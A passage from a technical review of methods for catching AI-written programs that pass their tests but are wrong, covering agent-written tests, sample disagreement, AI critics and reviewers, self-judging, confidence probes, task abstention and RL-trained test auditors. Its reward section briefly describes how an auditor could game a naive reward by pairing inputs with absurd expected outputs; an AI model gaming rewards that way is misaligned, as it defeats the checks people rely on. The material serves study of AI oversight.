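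Each of the five agents found between 514 and 597 wrong programs, and together they found 906. Even the most successful agent missed about a third of the total. In checks of these findings, newly written solutions agreed with the expected output in all 589 cases, and an author who reviewed 203 of the 906 by hand overturned none. However, the sample consists of the first 200 accepted C++ programs for each problem, so 2.9% is not an estimate for AtCoder as a whole.

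The official tests were still slightly better on programs that AtCoder had rejected. They caught 93.6% of these known bugs, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' tests and 82.7% for random inputs. The official tests and the agents' tests each caught bugs that the other missed, so the agents' tests are most useful as an addition to a good suite.

Many programs have no official suite, so the researchers also tried 41 recent problems from Codeforces, another contest site, which publishes only a few sample tests. They collected 63 wrong programs that passed the samples. With 50 inputs per problem, Claude Code's tests caught 95% of them. The best existing method, CodeContests+, caught 81%, and random inputs caught 45%. These percentages can be used to compare the methods, but they overstate the share of all wrong programs each method would catch, because the collection included only programs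 that at least one of the methods had caught.

Much of the agents' success seems to come from the variety of their inputs. In a separate test on 24 problems, the first few random inputs exposed many of the easier bugs, but later ones exposed almost no new bugs. After the fifth input, each additional random input caught 0.4% of the known bugs on average, compared with 2.6% for each additional agent input.

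### Writing a slow solution first

All three methods need at least one program that someone already trusts. When there isn't one, a model can sometimes write a brute-force solution, even if it can't write a fast one. He et al. had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a brute-force solution and ten generators for small, difficult inputs, then ran the solution on those inputs to get the expected outputs.

In one task, a program had to decide whether two rows of cards could be made to match, where some cards were wildcards that could stand for any of seven letters. The model failed to solve this directly, but its brute-force program, which tried every letter for every wildcard, gave the right outputs on short rows. On long rows, it would take too long to finish.

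On 165 AtCoder problems, these tests accepted 17.7% of wrong programs, while AceCoder's accepted 32.5%. Both methods rejected fewer than 3% of correct programs. However, a slow solution can't produce answers for large inputs. He and colleagues added one large test per problem, but it checks only that the program finishes in time, so a program that gives wrong outputs only on large inputs would still pass.

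### Disagreement between samples

Another substitute is to ask one model for several programs and see whether they agree. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, call their measure of disagreement "incoherence". For a given task, they define two quantities:

- The error *E* is the chance that one of the model's programs gives the wrong output on a random input.
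- The incoherence *I* is the chance that two of its programs, sampled independently, give different outputs on a random input.

Measuring *E* requires the right answers, but measuring *I* doesn't. If two programs give different outputs, at least one of them is wrong. The chance of that is no more than the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is wrong, so

*I* ≤ 2*E*

The error is therefore at least half the incoherence, so high incoherence is evidence of a problem. Suppose that on every input, 80% of a model's programs give the right answer and 20% give the same wrong one. Two programs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the error must be at least 16%, which is close to the true 20%. Now suppose that only 10% are right and 90% give the same wrong answer. The incoherence is 0.18, so the lower bound on the error is only 9%, although the true error is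 90%. Low incoherence therefore doesn't show that the programs are right.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, with ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs generated by altering existing ones, as EvalPlus does. Among tasks where they observed any wrong output, the programs' outputs differed on 66% of HumanEval tasks and 69% of MBPP tasks. Differing outputs flag a task as risky but don't identify which programs are wrong.

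Generating more programs, and more varied ones, improved detection much more than adding inputs did. With GPT-4o on MBPP, using two programs per task detected 40% of the faulty tasks, using ten detected 72%, and using fifty detected 81%. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 81%. Using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 increased it only from 68% to 74%.

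### Properties of a correct output

A tester can also check an output without knowing the right answer, by listing conditions that any correct output must satisfy. This is the idea behind property-based testing. For the lantern task, the most obvious condition is that the radius must light the whole street. With lanterns at 8 and 9, the flawed program's answer leaves most of the street dark, so it fails this check.

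Checking only that the whole street is lit is too weak, because a program that always returned the length of the street would pass every time. The task asks for the smallest radius, so the tester also has to check that a slightly smaller one would leave some part dark. Only the right answer meets both conditions. For other tasks, such as counting the ways to do something, checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, and the tester may have to settle for conditions that some wrong answers also meet.

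Some useful conditions relate two outputs to each other. Reversing the street moves the lanterns at 8 and 9 to 2 and 1, but it should not change the smallest radius. The flawed program returns 1.0 for the original street and 8.0 for the reversed one, so at least one answer is wrong.

### When programs share a mistake

If every program a model writes makes the same mistake, such as failing to handle the left end of the street, the programs all agree and the incoherence is zero. On MBPP tasks where Valentin and colleagues saw no disagreement, 19% of outputs were still wrong, compared with 30% across all tasks. On HumanEval, the figures were 5% and 11%. Some of these errors may come from vague task descriptions or faulty reference solutions, which the researchers acknowledge as possible problems.

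Using programs from different models doesn't remove the risk. Xie and colleagues took a majority vote among AI-written programs on 1,795 expected outputs for the Codeforces problems. In 15 cases, a wrong answer got more votes than the right one, which came from human solutions that had passed the site's full tests. Brute force confirmed the human answer in 13 of these cases, and the researchers judged that the other two followed the same pattern.

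Human solutions can also be wrong. Of the 125 findings withdrawn from the AtCoder audit, 123 came from a single problem where the eight reference solutions were the outliers. Without the larger vote, Xie and colleagues would have mistakenly reported 123 programs as wrong. In another problem, a newly written reference solution was based on the same misreading of the problem statement as the wrong programs, and only brute force exposed the mistake.

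Property checks can miss a bug when the same model writes the program and the check. A model that omits the left end of the street from the program could easily omit it from the check that the street is lit. The reversed-street check is safer in this case because it can expose the omission even if its author never thought about the left end.

### When several outputs are right

Comparing outputs works only if each input has one right answer. In one Codeforces task, a program receives the two ends of a range and has to find two different whole numbers in that range, one of which divides the other. For the range 1 to 10, the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 9) are both correct, so two correct programs can give different answers and a simple comparison would wrongly report a fault.

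One of Valentin and colleagues' main claims is that incoherence never produces false alarms, but their proof assumes that every input has a single correct output. On the Codeforces task, an input can have several correct outputs, so a model could write only correct programs and still have high incoherence.

He and colleagues found that 25.4% of their problems needed a more flexible check than direct comparison, so GPT-4o wrote a special checker for each. The checker for the Codeforces task ignores the reference output and tests whether the two numbers meet the conditions, so it is a complete property check. In another task, which allowed a small rounding error, TACO's tests rejected a correct program because its answer had a different number of decimal places.

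Xie and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by leaving out problems with more than one right answer, so their results provide little evidence of how well agents would audit tests for such problems.

### When inputs are illegal

Failing on an illegal input does not show that a program is wrong. In the Codeforces task, for example, the range 5 to 9 contains no valid pair, and the input rules exclude such ranges. Correct programs may crash, print nonsense or disagree with one another when given one. Most reference solutions might happen to agree, making a correct program with a different output look wrong. A property check would reject every possible answer.

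Machine-generated tests often fail programs on illegal inputs. The five AtCoder agents flagged 906 programs that were really wrong and another 1,094 that failed only on illegal inputs. He et al. had a similar problem with AFL++, a standard tool that randomly changes inputs. It produced so many illegal inputs for contest problems that only 30% of correct programs passed its tests, compared with 87% for their own tests.

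Each of the three main methods therefore filters its inputs. Liu and colleagues wrote explicit rules for 83 of the 164 HumanEval tasks. He and colleagues had GPT-4o write a validator for each problem, but let it skip any rule that would take too long to check. Xie and colleagues tested their validators most thoroughly, with 416 illegal inputs, including trees with loops and lists with forbidden duplicates. The validators rejected all of them. But a validator can enforce only the rules that the problem states clearly, and everyday requests for code often don't specify which inputs are allowed.

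## Judging code by reading it

The methods in the previous section all run the program. An auditor can also judge code by reading it, as a human reviewer often does. Without a test input or an expected output, a careful reader could notice that the lantern program ignores the left end of the street. But a reader's report is only an opinion until someone confirms it, and a mistaken report can sound as convincing as a correct one.

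An AI critic is an auditor that reads the task description and the code but runs nothing. Some critics describe the fault, which a person can then investigate. Others only say whether the code is correct or wrong. A critic can also give a score, such as a 70% chance that the program is wrong, and the user sets the threshold for reporting a program. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong programs but also raises more false alarms.

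### CriticGPT and planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic that OpenAI trained from a GPT-4 model to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. Those ratings become training rewards, so a rater who misses a bug ends up rewarding it. The critic received a question and an answer, and wrote comments that each quoted the code they referred to.

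To train it, the researchers needed code with known bugs. Contractors took programs that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each one as if they had found it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, the researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although they didn't strictly enforce this. The training then had four steps:

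1. The model wrote several critiques of each program.
2. Contractors rated the critiques on whether they caught the planted bug, overlooked anything serious, or included invented bugs and trivial complaints. They also gave an overall rating.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

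Planting the bugs made the ratings more reliable, since a contractor who knows where the bug is can easily tell whether a critique found it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

McAleese and colleagues compared the models' critiques with reviews by human contractors. These contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred the model's more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors. The models also caught more of the planted bugs. The researchers think this was mainly because the human reviewers made fewer comments, and partly because some of them didn't know the software libraries involved.

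The natural errors were all bugs that a human rater had already noticed, so the 63% is weak evidence about bugs that people overlook. In a more relevant experiment, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with only 6% of "flawless" answers when second raters saw no critique. However, most of these answers weren't code, and the 24% excludes answers where CriticGPT reported no problem.

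Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented ones. The researchers could adjust this balance with a search that produced 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total of

reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. At every bonus setting, the models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. The best compromise was to have a person start from CriticGPT's comments and delete the doubtful ones. These teams of a person and a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

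### When most reports are false alarms

Even a fairly accurate critic can produce mostly false alarms if few of the programs it reads are wrong. Suppose a critic reads 1,000 programs, of which 5% are wrong, and flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. It would flag 40 wrong programs and 95 correct ones, so about 70% of its alarms would be false.

| | Critic reports a fault | Critic reports nothing | Total |
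|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong programs** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Correct programs** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the critic's 135 reports (30%) are true, so a developer who follows one up will usually find nothing wrong. The critic is still informative, because just 1.2% of the programs it doesn't report are wrong, compared with 5% of all the programs.

If *w* is the share of programs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the critic catches and *a* its false-alarm rate, the share of reports that are true is

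*wc* / (*wc* + (1 − *w*)*a*)

If the critic caught every wrong program instead of 80% of them, the share of its reports that are true would rise only from 30% to 34%. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise that share to 81%. The proportion of programs that are wrong matters just as much. If 500 of 1,000 programs were wrong, the original critic would make 400 true reports and 50 false ones, so 89% of its reports would be true.

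This makes silent failures hard to detect. Once a good test suite has removed most of the wrong programs, *w* is small. The remaining bugs may also be harder to see, which would lower *c*.

### Reviewing code at scale

OpenAI's later work on code review puts more weight on avoiding false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer trained as part of the coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They argue that developers will stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, so a finding is worth reporting only if this quantity is positive:

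P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If 30% of reports are true, as in the example above, and each takes 15 minutes to check, a true report has to save more than 50 minutes for the reports to be worthwhile on average, even if false alarms do no other harm. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They recommend the opposite balance for automated checks used to train a code-writing model, where catching as many mistakes as possible matters more than avoiding every false alarm.

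When GPT-5 saw only the lines that had changed, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole project and the ability to run code, it found more problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved both results further. Because the deployed reviewer also runs code, its results don't show how well reading alone works.

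By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. When an author acts on a comment, that suggests the comment was useful, but it doesn't prove that the code was wrong. The figures also don't measure bugs in the 64% of agent-written changes that received no comment. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

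The study also varied how much computation the reviewer could use. With a small fraction of the computation the solver had used to write the code, the reviewer still found a large share of the known serious problems. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms. But as computation was reduced, performance fell faster on code written by the model than on code written by people. The test counted only problems that people had already confirmed, so it can't measure how many other problems the reviewer missed.

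Meta lets an automated system approve some code changes. According to *RADAR at Meta* (2026), a blog post that relays the company's figures, the system reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The merged changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate for human-reviewed code. However, RADAR stands for "Risk Aware Diff Auto Review", so it may merge mainly low-risk changes, which would have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them.

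### How well judges rank programs

Two critics can be equally good at telling wrong programs from correct ones but use different thresholds, so comparing their catch rates alone can mislead. Researchers often use AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the critic gives a randomly chosen wrong program a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A critic that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always scores the wrong program higher has an AUC of 1.

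For example, suppose a critic gives two wrong programs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong program with a correct one. The wrong program has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

AUC takes no account of how common wrong programs are, so a high value doesn't mean that most reports will be true. To turn it into a catch rate, one has to assume something about how the scores are spread. If they follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, a critic that raises false alarms on 10% of correct programs would catch:

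| AUC | Wrong programs caught |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | 88% |
| 0.90 | 70% |
| 0.62 | 20% |

With an AUC of 0.62, the critic in the 1,000-program example would make about 10 true reports and 95 false ones.

### Judges and their own false passes

Zhang tested whether strong models could recognise false passes on MBPP by reading the code without running it. The judges had to separate confirmed false passes from correct programs, all written by two small models with 1 and 1.3 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 did this with an AUC of 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 0.89 to 0.90, while code length alone gave only 0.63 to 0.67. GPT-5.6 had previously reviewed the project's files, so DeepSeek's result is safer to rely on. A third judge, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, was less accurate.

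DeepSeek and MiMo then judged programs that they had written themselves, and did much worse:

| Judge | AUC on small models' false passes | AUC on its own false passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.96 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.89–0.90 | 0.62 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The two columns come from different pools of programs, so the drop doesn't show that models can't detect their own mistakes. A stronger model's false passes may be harder for anyone to recognise.

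To separate these explanations, Zhang also had DeepSeek and MiMo judge each other's programs. The AUC of the model that wrote the programs differed from the other model's by 0.025 in one pool and 0.048 in the other, and both confidence intervals included zero. All four AUCs were between 0.59 and 0.64. This fits the explanation that the programs were harder to judge, but the test of whether models do worse at judging their own code was officially unresolved. They could still have a small disadvantage, or a difference in the two models' judging abilities could be hiding one.

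Even these low scores may overstate how well the judges recognised bugs. For about 80% of the false passes, the pool contained no correct program for the same task. A judge could therefore have scored above chance by recognising which tasks tend to produce false passes, without finding a bug in any program.

Zhang also told the judges who had written the code, sometimes falsely. When DeepSeek was told that false passes were its own, it became relatively harsher on those it had written and relatively more lenient on those MiMo had written. The labels had no detectable effect on MiMo. Neither judge showed signs of protecting its own work, but the experiment can't explain DeepSeek's reaction, which may have depended on the kinds of mistakes in each model's false passes.

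GPT-5.6 also read the two stronger models' programs, in a single session. It did better than DeepSeek and MiMo but still fell well short of the scores on the small models' programs. These results cover only two models' programs on one set of short exercises, so they may not apply to newer models. They do show that a judge's success on a weak model's mistakes is a poor guide to its success on a stronger model's.

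### The solver's own confidence

A language model writes a program in small pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The average probability of the program's tokens is a measure of confidence that takes little extra computation, since it needs no second model and no tests. If wrong programs had lower averages, developers could use the average to decide which programs to check.

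In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested whether measures of confidence and uncertainty can separate correct programs from wrong ones, using four coding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On HumanEval+, Code Llama's average confidence was 0.962 for correct programs and 0.956 for wrong ones. They tried 17 measures of uncertainty, including disagreement between samples and another model's estimate of whether the program would pass. The best measure for each model and benchmark had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.70, and no single measure was best for every model and benchmark.

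Token probabilities measure how predictable the text is, and a wrong program can be very predictable. In one example, a task required comparing every pair of items in a list, but the model's program compared only neighbouring items. It received about the same confidence score as a correct program for the same task.

On BigCodeBench, a harder set of tasks that use many software libraries, two of the models assigned higher confidence to wrong programs than to correct ones. Code Llama's confidence averaged 0.956 on wrong programs and 0.943 on correct ones. Keeping only the 10% of its programs with the highest confidence left no correct programs, although 6.5% of the full set were correct. On MBPP+, the same filter raised the correct share from 46% to 66%. A confidence filter that works on one kind of task can therefore be useless or harmful on another.

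Calibration can correct some of the overconfidence by converting a model's scores into probabilities that match how often it has been right. On BigCodeBench, this cut the average squared error of Code Llama's confidence from 0.856 to 0.061. But giving every program the same 6.5% chance of being correct would have produced almost the same error. Calibration made the model's confidence more realistic overall without showing which programs were wrong.

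Rathnasuriya and Yang also told the models to write a program only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to answer "I don't know". One task asked whether a number is the difference of two squares. OpenCoder wrote a program that checked for a *sum* of two squares instead of abstaining. The researchers report the same general pattern in the other models.

Asking a model to judge its finished program may not work much better. In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) asked five models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters whether their own code was correct. The models often approved wrong programs. On tasks set in larger projects, Code Llama-13B's judgments were right only 19% of the time, about as often as if it had approved every program.

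All these studies cover wrong programs in general, including many that ordinary tests would catch. They don't measure how well confidence identifies the wrong programs among those that have already passed their tests.

### Probes on internal states

As a model reads and writes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. These can contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. Here, a probe is a small classifier trained to predict from the hidden states whether a program is correct. Using one requires access to the hidden states, which most users of commercial models don't have.

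Bui and colleagues generated ten programs per task with each of five models and labeled them by running the benchmarks' tests. They trained a probe called OPENIA on the hidden state at the last token. The table compares its accuracy with that of two judges that read the same programs, the model itself and OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Test | OPENIA | The model itself | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the same benchmarks | 73–79% | 38–68% | 75–86% |
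| Trained on MBPP, tested on HumanEval | 56–69% | 27–61% | 93–97% |
| Tasks in larger projects | 75–86% | 19–74% | 70–87% |

The probe usually did better than the model's own verdict, but on the short exercises, a stronger outside model that read the code often did better still. The results on larger projects look good mainly because 75% to 88% of the programs sampled from each model were wrong. Calling every program wrong would have been about as accurate as the probe.

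The labels are a more basic problem for detecting silent failures. Bui and colleagues labeled a program correct if it passed the benchmark's tests, which for HumanEval and MBPP are the small base suites. Any incorrect program that passes these tests is therefore labeled correct in both the probe's training and evaluation data. A probe for silent failures would need labels from stronger tests.

Another common test is to have a probe choose the correct program from four candidates. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, report that an earlier probe was right at most 41% to 63% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, and did better than both token-level and stated confidence. They varied the probe's design, the tokens it used and the wording of the prompt. On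 BigCodeBench, the best combination was right 71% to 77% of the time, but on HumanEval the best combination was different for each model. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) describes a probe that learns which hidden states to use instead of using a fixed choice.

The probes also depended heavily on their training data. When Ribeiro and colleagues trained the best BigCodeBench combination on a separate set of artificial tasks, it chose correctly only 16% to 28% of the time, no better than guessing. Some other combinations transferred well, including one trained on MBPP+ that reached 79% on HumanEval with the model Qwen.

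The uneven results may be due to the training pairs, which matched a benchmark's reference solution with a wrong program written by a model. The two programs could also differ in style and length, and a probe might learn those differences instead of correctness. Ribeiro and colleagues tried to prevent this by planting small bugs in the reference solutions, so that each pair differed mainly in the bug. On BigCodeBench, the resulting probes separated such pairs accurately but were no better at choosing among ordinary candidates.

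A probe can predict whether a model's code will pass before the model writes it. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used the hidden state of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B at the end of the prompt. On 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, the probe predicted with an AUC of 0.88 whether the model's first program would pass. Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, but removing the effect of prompt length lowered the AUC only to 0.84, and predicting from length alone gave 0.66.

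Such a probe most likely detects tasks that are difficult for the model. It can't have found a bug, since there was no program to examine. Di Cicco's tasks ranged from easy to hard, and the study controlled for prompt length but not for difficulty. The probe's prediction can't help choose between two programs for the same task, but it could help a solver decide which tasks to decline.

### Declining the task

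A solver that abstains from tasks it is likely to get wrong will produce fewer wrong programs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, define when it should do so. Suppose a model writes *n* programs for a task and *c* of them are correct. If someone picks *k* of them at random, the chance that all *k* are wrong is

C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

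where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The model should decline if this chance is above a chosen limit. The researchers used *k* = 3 and a limit of 20%. If 4 programs out of 10 are correct, the chance is 20/120, or 17%, so the model should attempt the task. If only 3 are correct, the chance is 35/120, or 29%, and it should decline.

This standard is generous because it assumes three attempts and some way to recognise a correct program. A task can meet it when only about 42% of the model's programs are correct, so a user who takes the first program would get a wrong one more than half the time.

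In practice, nobody knows how many of the programs are correct. The researchers' method, CodeRefuser, estimates whether to decline from how much the programs agree, much like the incoherence measure in the previous section. It therefore runs code and is not a pure reading method:

1. The model writes 64 programs and 64 tests for the task.
2. CodeRefuser discards tests that make many programs crash or give widely different outputs, since their inputs are probably illegal.
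3. It groups together programs that give the same outputs on the remaining tests.
4. If no group is large enough, the model declines the task.

The researchers set the thresholds beforehand on tasks with trusted tests. They compared CodeRefuser with a rule based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the model's own text is. The table gives their results on HumanEval. The middle column, calculated from the published scores, shows what share of the tasks the model should have declined were in fact declined.

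| Model | CodeRefuser: refusals that were right | CodeRefuser: unsuitable tasks declined | Perplexity: refusals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 72% | 68% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 73% | 43% | 22% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 92% | 92% | 72% |
| WizardCoder-33B | 61% | 72% | 41% |

For DeepSeek-Coder, the perplexity rule scored the same as it would have by declining every task. Across the four models on HumanEval and MBPP, CodeRefuser had a higher share of correct refusals than the best existing method, by an average of 26.5 percentage points. In a test with Qwen on MBPP, both rules could keep the risk within the limit, but CodeRefuser declined about 30% of tasks, while the perplexity rule declined more than 80%.

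CodeRefuser guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that the risk on accepted tasks stays within the limit, but only if new tasks resemble those used to set the thresholds. When thresholds set on MBPP were tested on HumanEval, the share of Qwen's refusals that were right fell from 73% to 41%, although the other three models' results changed much less. The guarantee also depends on the trusted tests, which here were the benchmarks' small base suites. If most of a model's programs share a mistake that these tests miss, accepting the task counts as a success.

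## Training a model to write tests that expose bugs

A critic may report that the lantern program ignores the left end of the street, but someone still has to check whether this is true. If the auditor proposes a test instead, a computer can check it by running the test. Several groups have trained auditors to write such tests by having them practice on programs already known to be wrong.

### What earns the reward

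During training, the auditor reads the task and a wrong program, then proposes an input and an expected output. The training system runs the input on a reference solution and on the wrong program. The auditor receives a reward of 1 if the reference solution gives the expected output and the wrong program doesn't, and 0 otherwise.

For the lantern program and a street of length 10, the rule works like this:

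| Lanterns | Expected output | Reference solution's output | Wrong program's output | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | 8 | 8 | 1 | Sound and revealing | 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 | Unsound | 0 |
| 1 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Sound, but reveals nothing | 0 |

The wrong program fails the second test too, because it outputs 1 instead of 9. But a correct program would also fail it. If the auditor earned a reward whenever the program failed, it could skip looking for bugs and pair any input with an absurd expected answer, such as −1, so that every program would fail. Rewarding soundness alone favours inputs so easy that even the wrong program handles them.

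Running the reference solution doesn't show that an input is legal. A lantern can't be at position 12 on a street of length 10, but a simple reference solution would still answer 12, and the flawed program would answer −2. A test with that input and the answer 12 would earn the reward unless a separate validator rejected the input.

### Why the reward is rare

The auditor has to find an input that reveals the bug and work out the correct output, and doing better at one often means doing worse at the other. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin et al., 2025) measured this trade-off on 170 incorrect programs that passed between 50% and 95% of their tests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model first wrote tests from the task alone, then wrote tests meant to break the program it was given.

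| Instruction | Inputs that expose the bug | Correct expected outputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a test for the task | 26% | 57% | 14% |
| Write a test that breaks this program | 40% | 41% | 15% |

Reading the program helped the model find better inputs, but these were often edge cases whose answers it got wrong, so the share of useful tests hardly changed.

Such low success rates are a problem for GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter coding model not yet trained for this task wrote a sound, revealing test only 4.6% of the time on one benchmark. At that rate, a group of eight attempts contains no rewarded test 68% of the time, and the model learns nothing from it. The real share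 would be higher, because the successes cluster on the easier bugs.

Prasad and colleagues avoided the problem by training on worked examples. They had a model introduce errors into reference solutions, kept inputs for which the original and altered versions produced different outputs, and took the expected outputs from the reference solutions. Training on these examples raised the Qwen model's share of useful tests from 15% to 20%.

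### Sound tests first, revealing tests second

In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) described a way to make the reward less rare at the start. In their method, Test Cases Scaling (TCS), one model acts as both solver and auditor. They trained versions of the model with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 6,318 contest problems, each with at least 50 tests and a solution that passes them all.

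The solver's recent programs supply the auditor's practice material, so the bugs change as the solver improves. The auditor's training has two stages:

1. **Soundness:** The auditor reads any program that runs, right or wrong. It earns 1 if the reference solution gives the expected output and the test doesn't copy an example from the problem statement.
2. **Revealing bugs:** The system discards the stored programs and from then on keeps only those that run but fail at least one of the problem's tests. To earn 1, a test must now also make the wrong program fail.

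Training switches to the second reward when about 75% of the auditor's tests earn the first, which took 200 training steps for the smaller model and 40 for the larger one. When Xu and colleagues used the second reward from the start, the auditor received almost no reward for many steps.

The auditor earns 1 if the reference solution runs normally and gives the expected output while the wrong program crashes or times out. Programs with syntax errors never enter the store, since any input would expose them. The reward encourages the auditor to look for unhandled cases and endless loops, but some rewarded tests expose a slow program rather than one that gives wrong results. The reward doesn't include a check that the input is legal.

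Xu and colleagues evaluated the auditor mainly by using its tests to choose among programs. On TACO's contest problems, the solver wrote 16 programs per problem and the auditor wrote one test for each program. Every program ran on all 16 tests, and the one that passed the most became the answer. The table gives the smaller model's results, obtained without the problem's own tests.

| What the model trained on | Correct on one attempt | Correct after choosing with its own tests |
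|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Writing programs | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Writing tests | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| Both (TCS) | 12.3% | 20.5% |

Training on programs alone made the solver better but did little to make its tests more useful. The larger TCS model scored 24.1% on one attempt and 35.4% with its own tests, up from 14.4% and 18.7% before training.

The second stage accounts for part of this improvement. Xu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the first reward throughout, then filtered its programs with one official test before applying the model's own tests. Those tests raised the result by 0.9 points, from 35.8% to 36.7%. The two-stage model's tests raised its result by 3.1 points, from 36.3% to 39.4%.

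A formula in the paper shows why both stages matter. Let α be the share of tests with a wrong expected output, and let δ be the share that are sound and expose a given wrong program, taking the program that is hardest to expose. With *N* programs, at least one of them correct, and *K* independent tests, the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

(*N* − 1) × exp(−*K*(δ − α)² / 2)

The guarantee requires δ to be larger than α because unsound tests can count against a correct program, while revealing tests count against a wrong one. The first stage lowers α and the second raises δ. But the guarantee is loose. With 16 programs, δ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, it takes about 285 tests to bring the limit to 5%, and with 16 tests there is no guarantee. Tests from one model are also unlikely to be independent. In the experiments, using four tests per program instead of one added only 1.1 to 1.8 points.

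These results show that the tests are useful for choosing between programs. Xu and colleagues don't report how often a single test exposes a bug, which matters more to someone checking one program.

### Good inputs lost to wrong answers

Another September 2026 study measured how many bugs a model misses because it finds the right input but gives the wrong answer. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, had Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, write five tests for each task. The model saw only the task description, so it couldn't aim at a particular program. The researchers then ran its inputs on 5 to 8 reference solutions and 5 to 19 wrong programs per task, and calculated two rates:

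- **Potential detection** is the share of wrong programs that the inputs would expose if someone supplied the correct outputs.
- **Effective detection** is the share that the tests expose with the model's own expected outputs, counting only tests whose expected output is correct.

Suppose one test could expose bugs in programs A and B, and another could expose bugs in B and C. If only the first test has the correct expected output, the suite misses the bug in C but still catches the one in B.

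Before training, potential detection on 142 tasks was 24.1% and effective detection was 12.2%, so the model missed about half of the bugs that its inputs could have exposed because its answers were wrong.

Liang and colleagues used GRPO to train the model with three different rewards. All three gave credit for legal-looking inputs, correct expected outputs and a tidy format. The second also gave credit for effective detection, and the third for both effective and potential detection. An input could therefore earn some credit under the third reward even when the model got the expected output wrong. The table gives averages over three training runs of 50 steps each.

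| Reward | Fully correct tests | Potential detection | Effective detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6% | 24.1% | 12.2% |
| Correctness only | 47.0% | 21.6% | 14.4% |
| Correctness and effective detection | 45.6% | 23.6% | 14.2% |
| Correctness, effective and potential detection | 40.7% | 24.4% | 13.7% |

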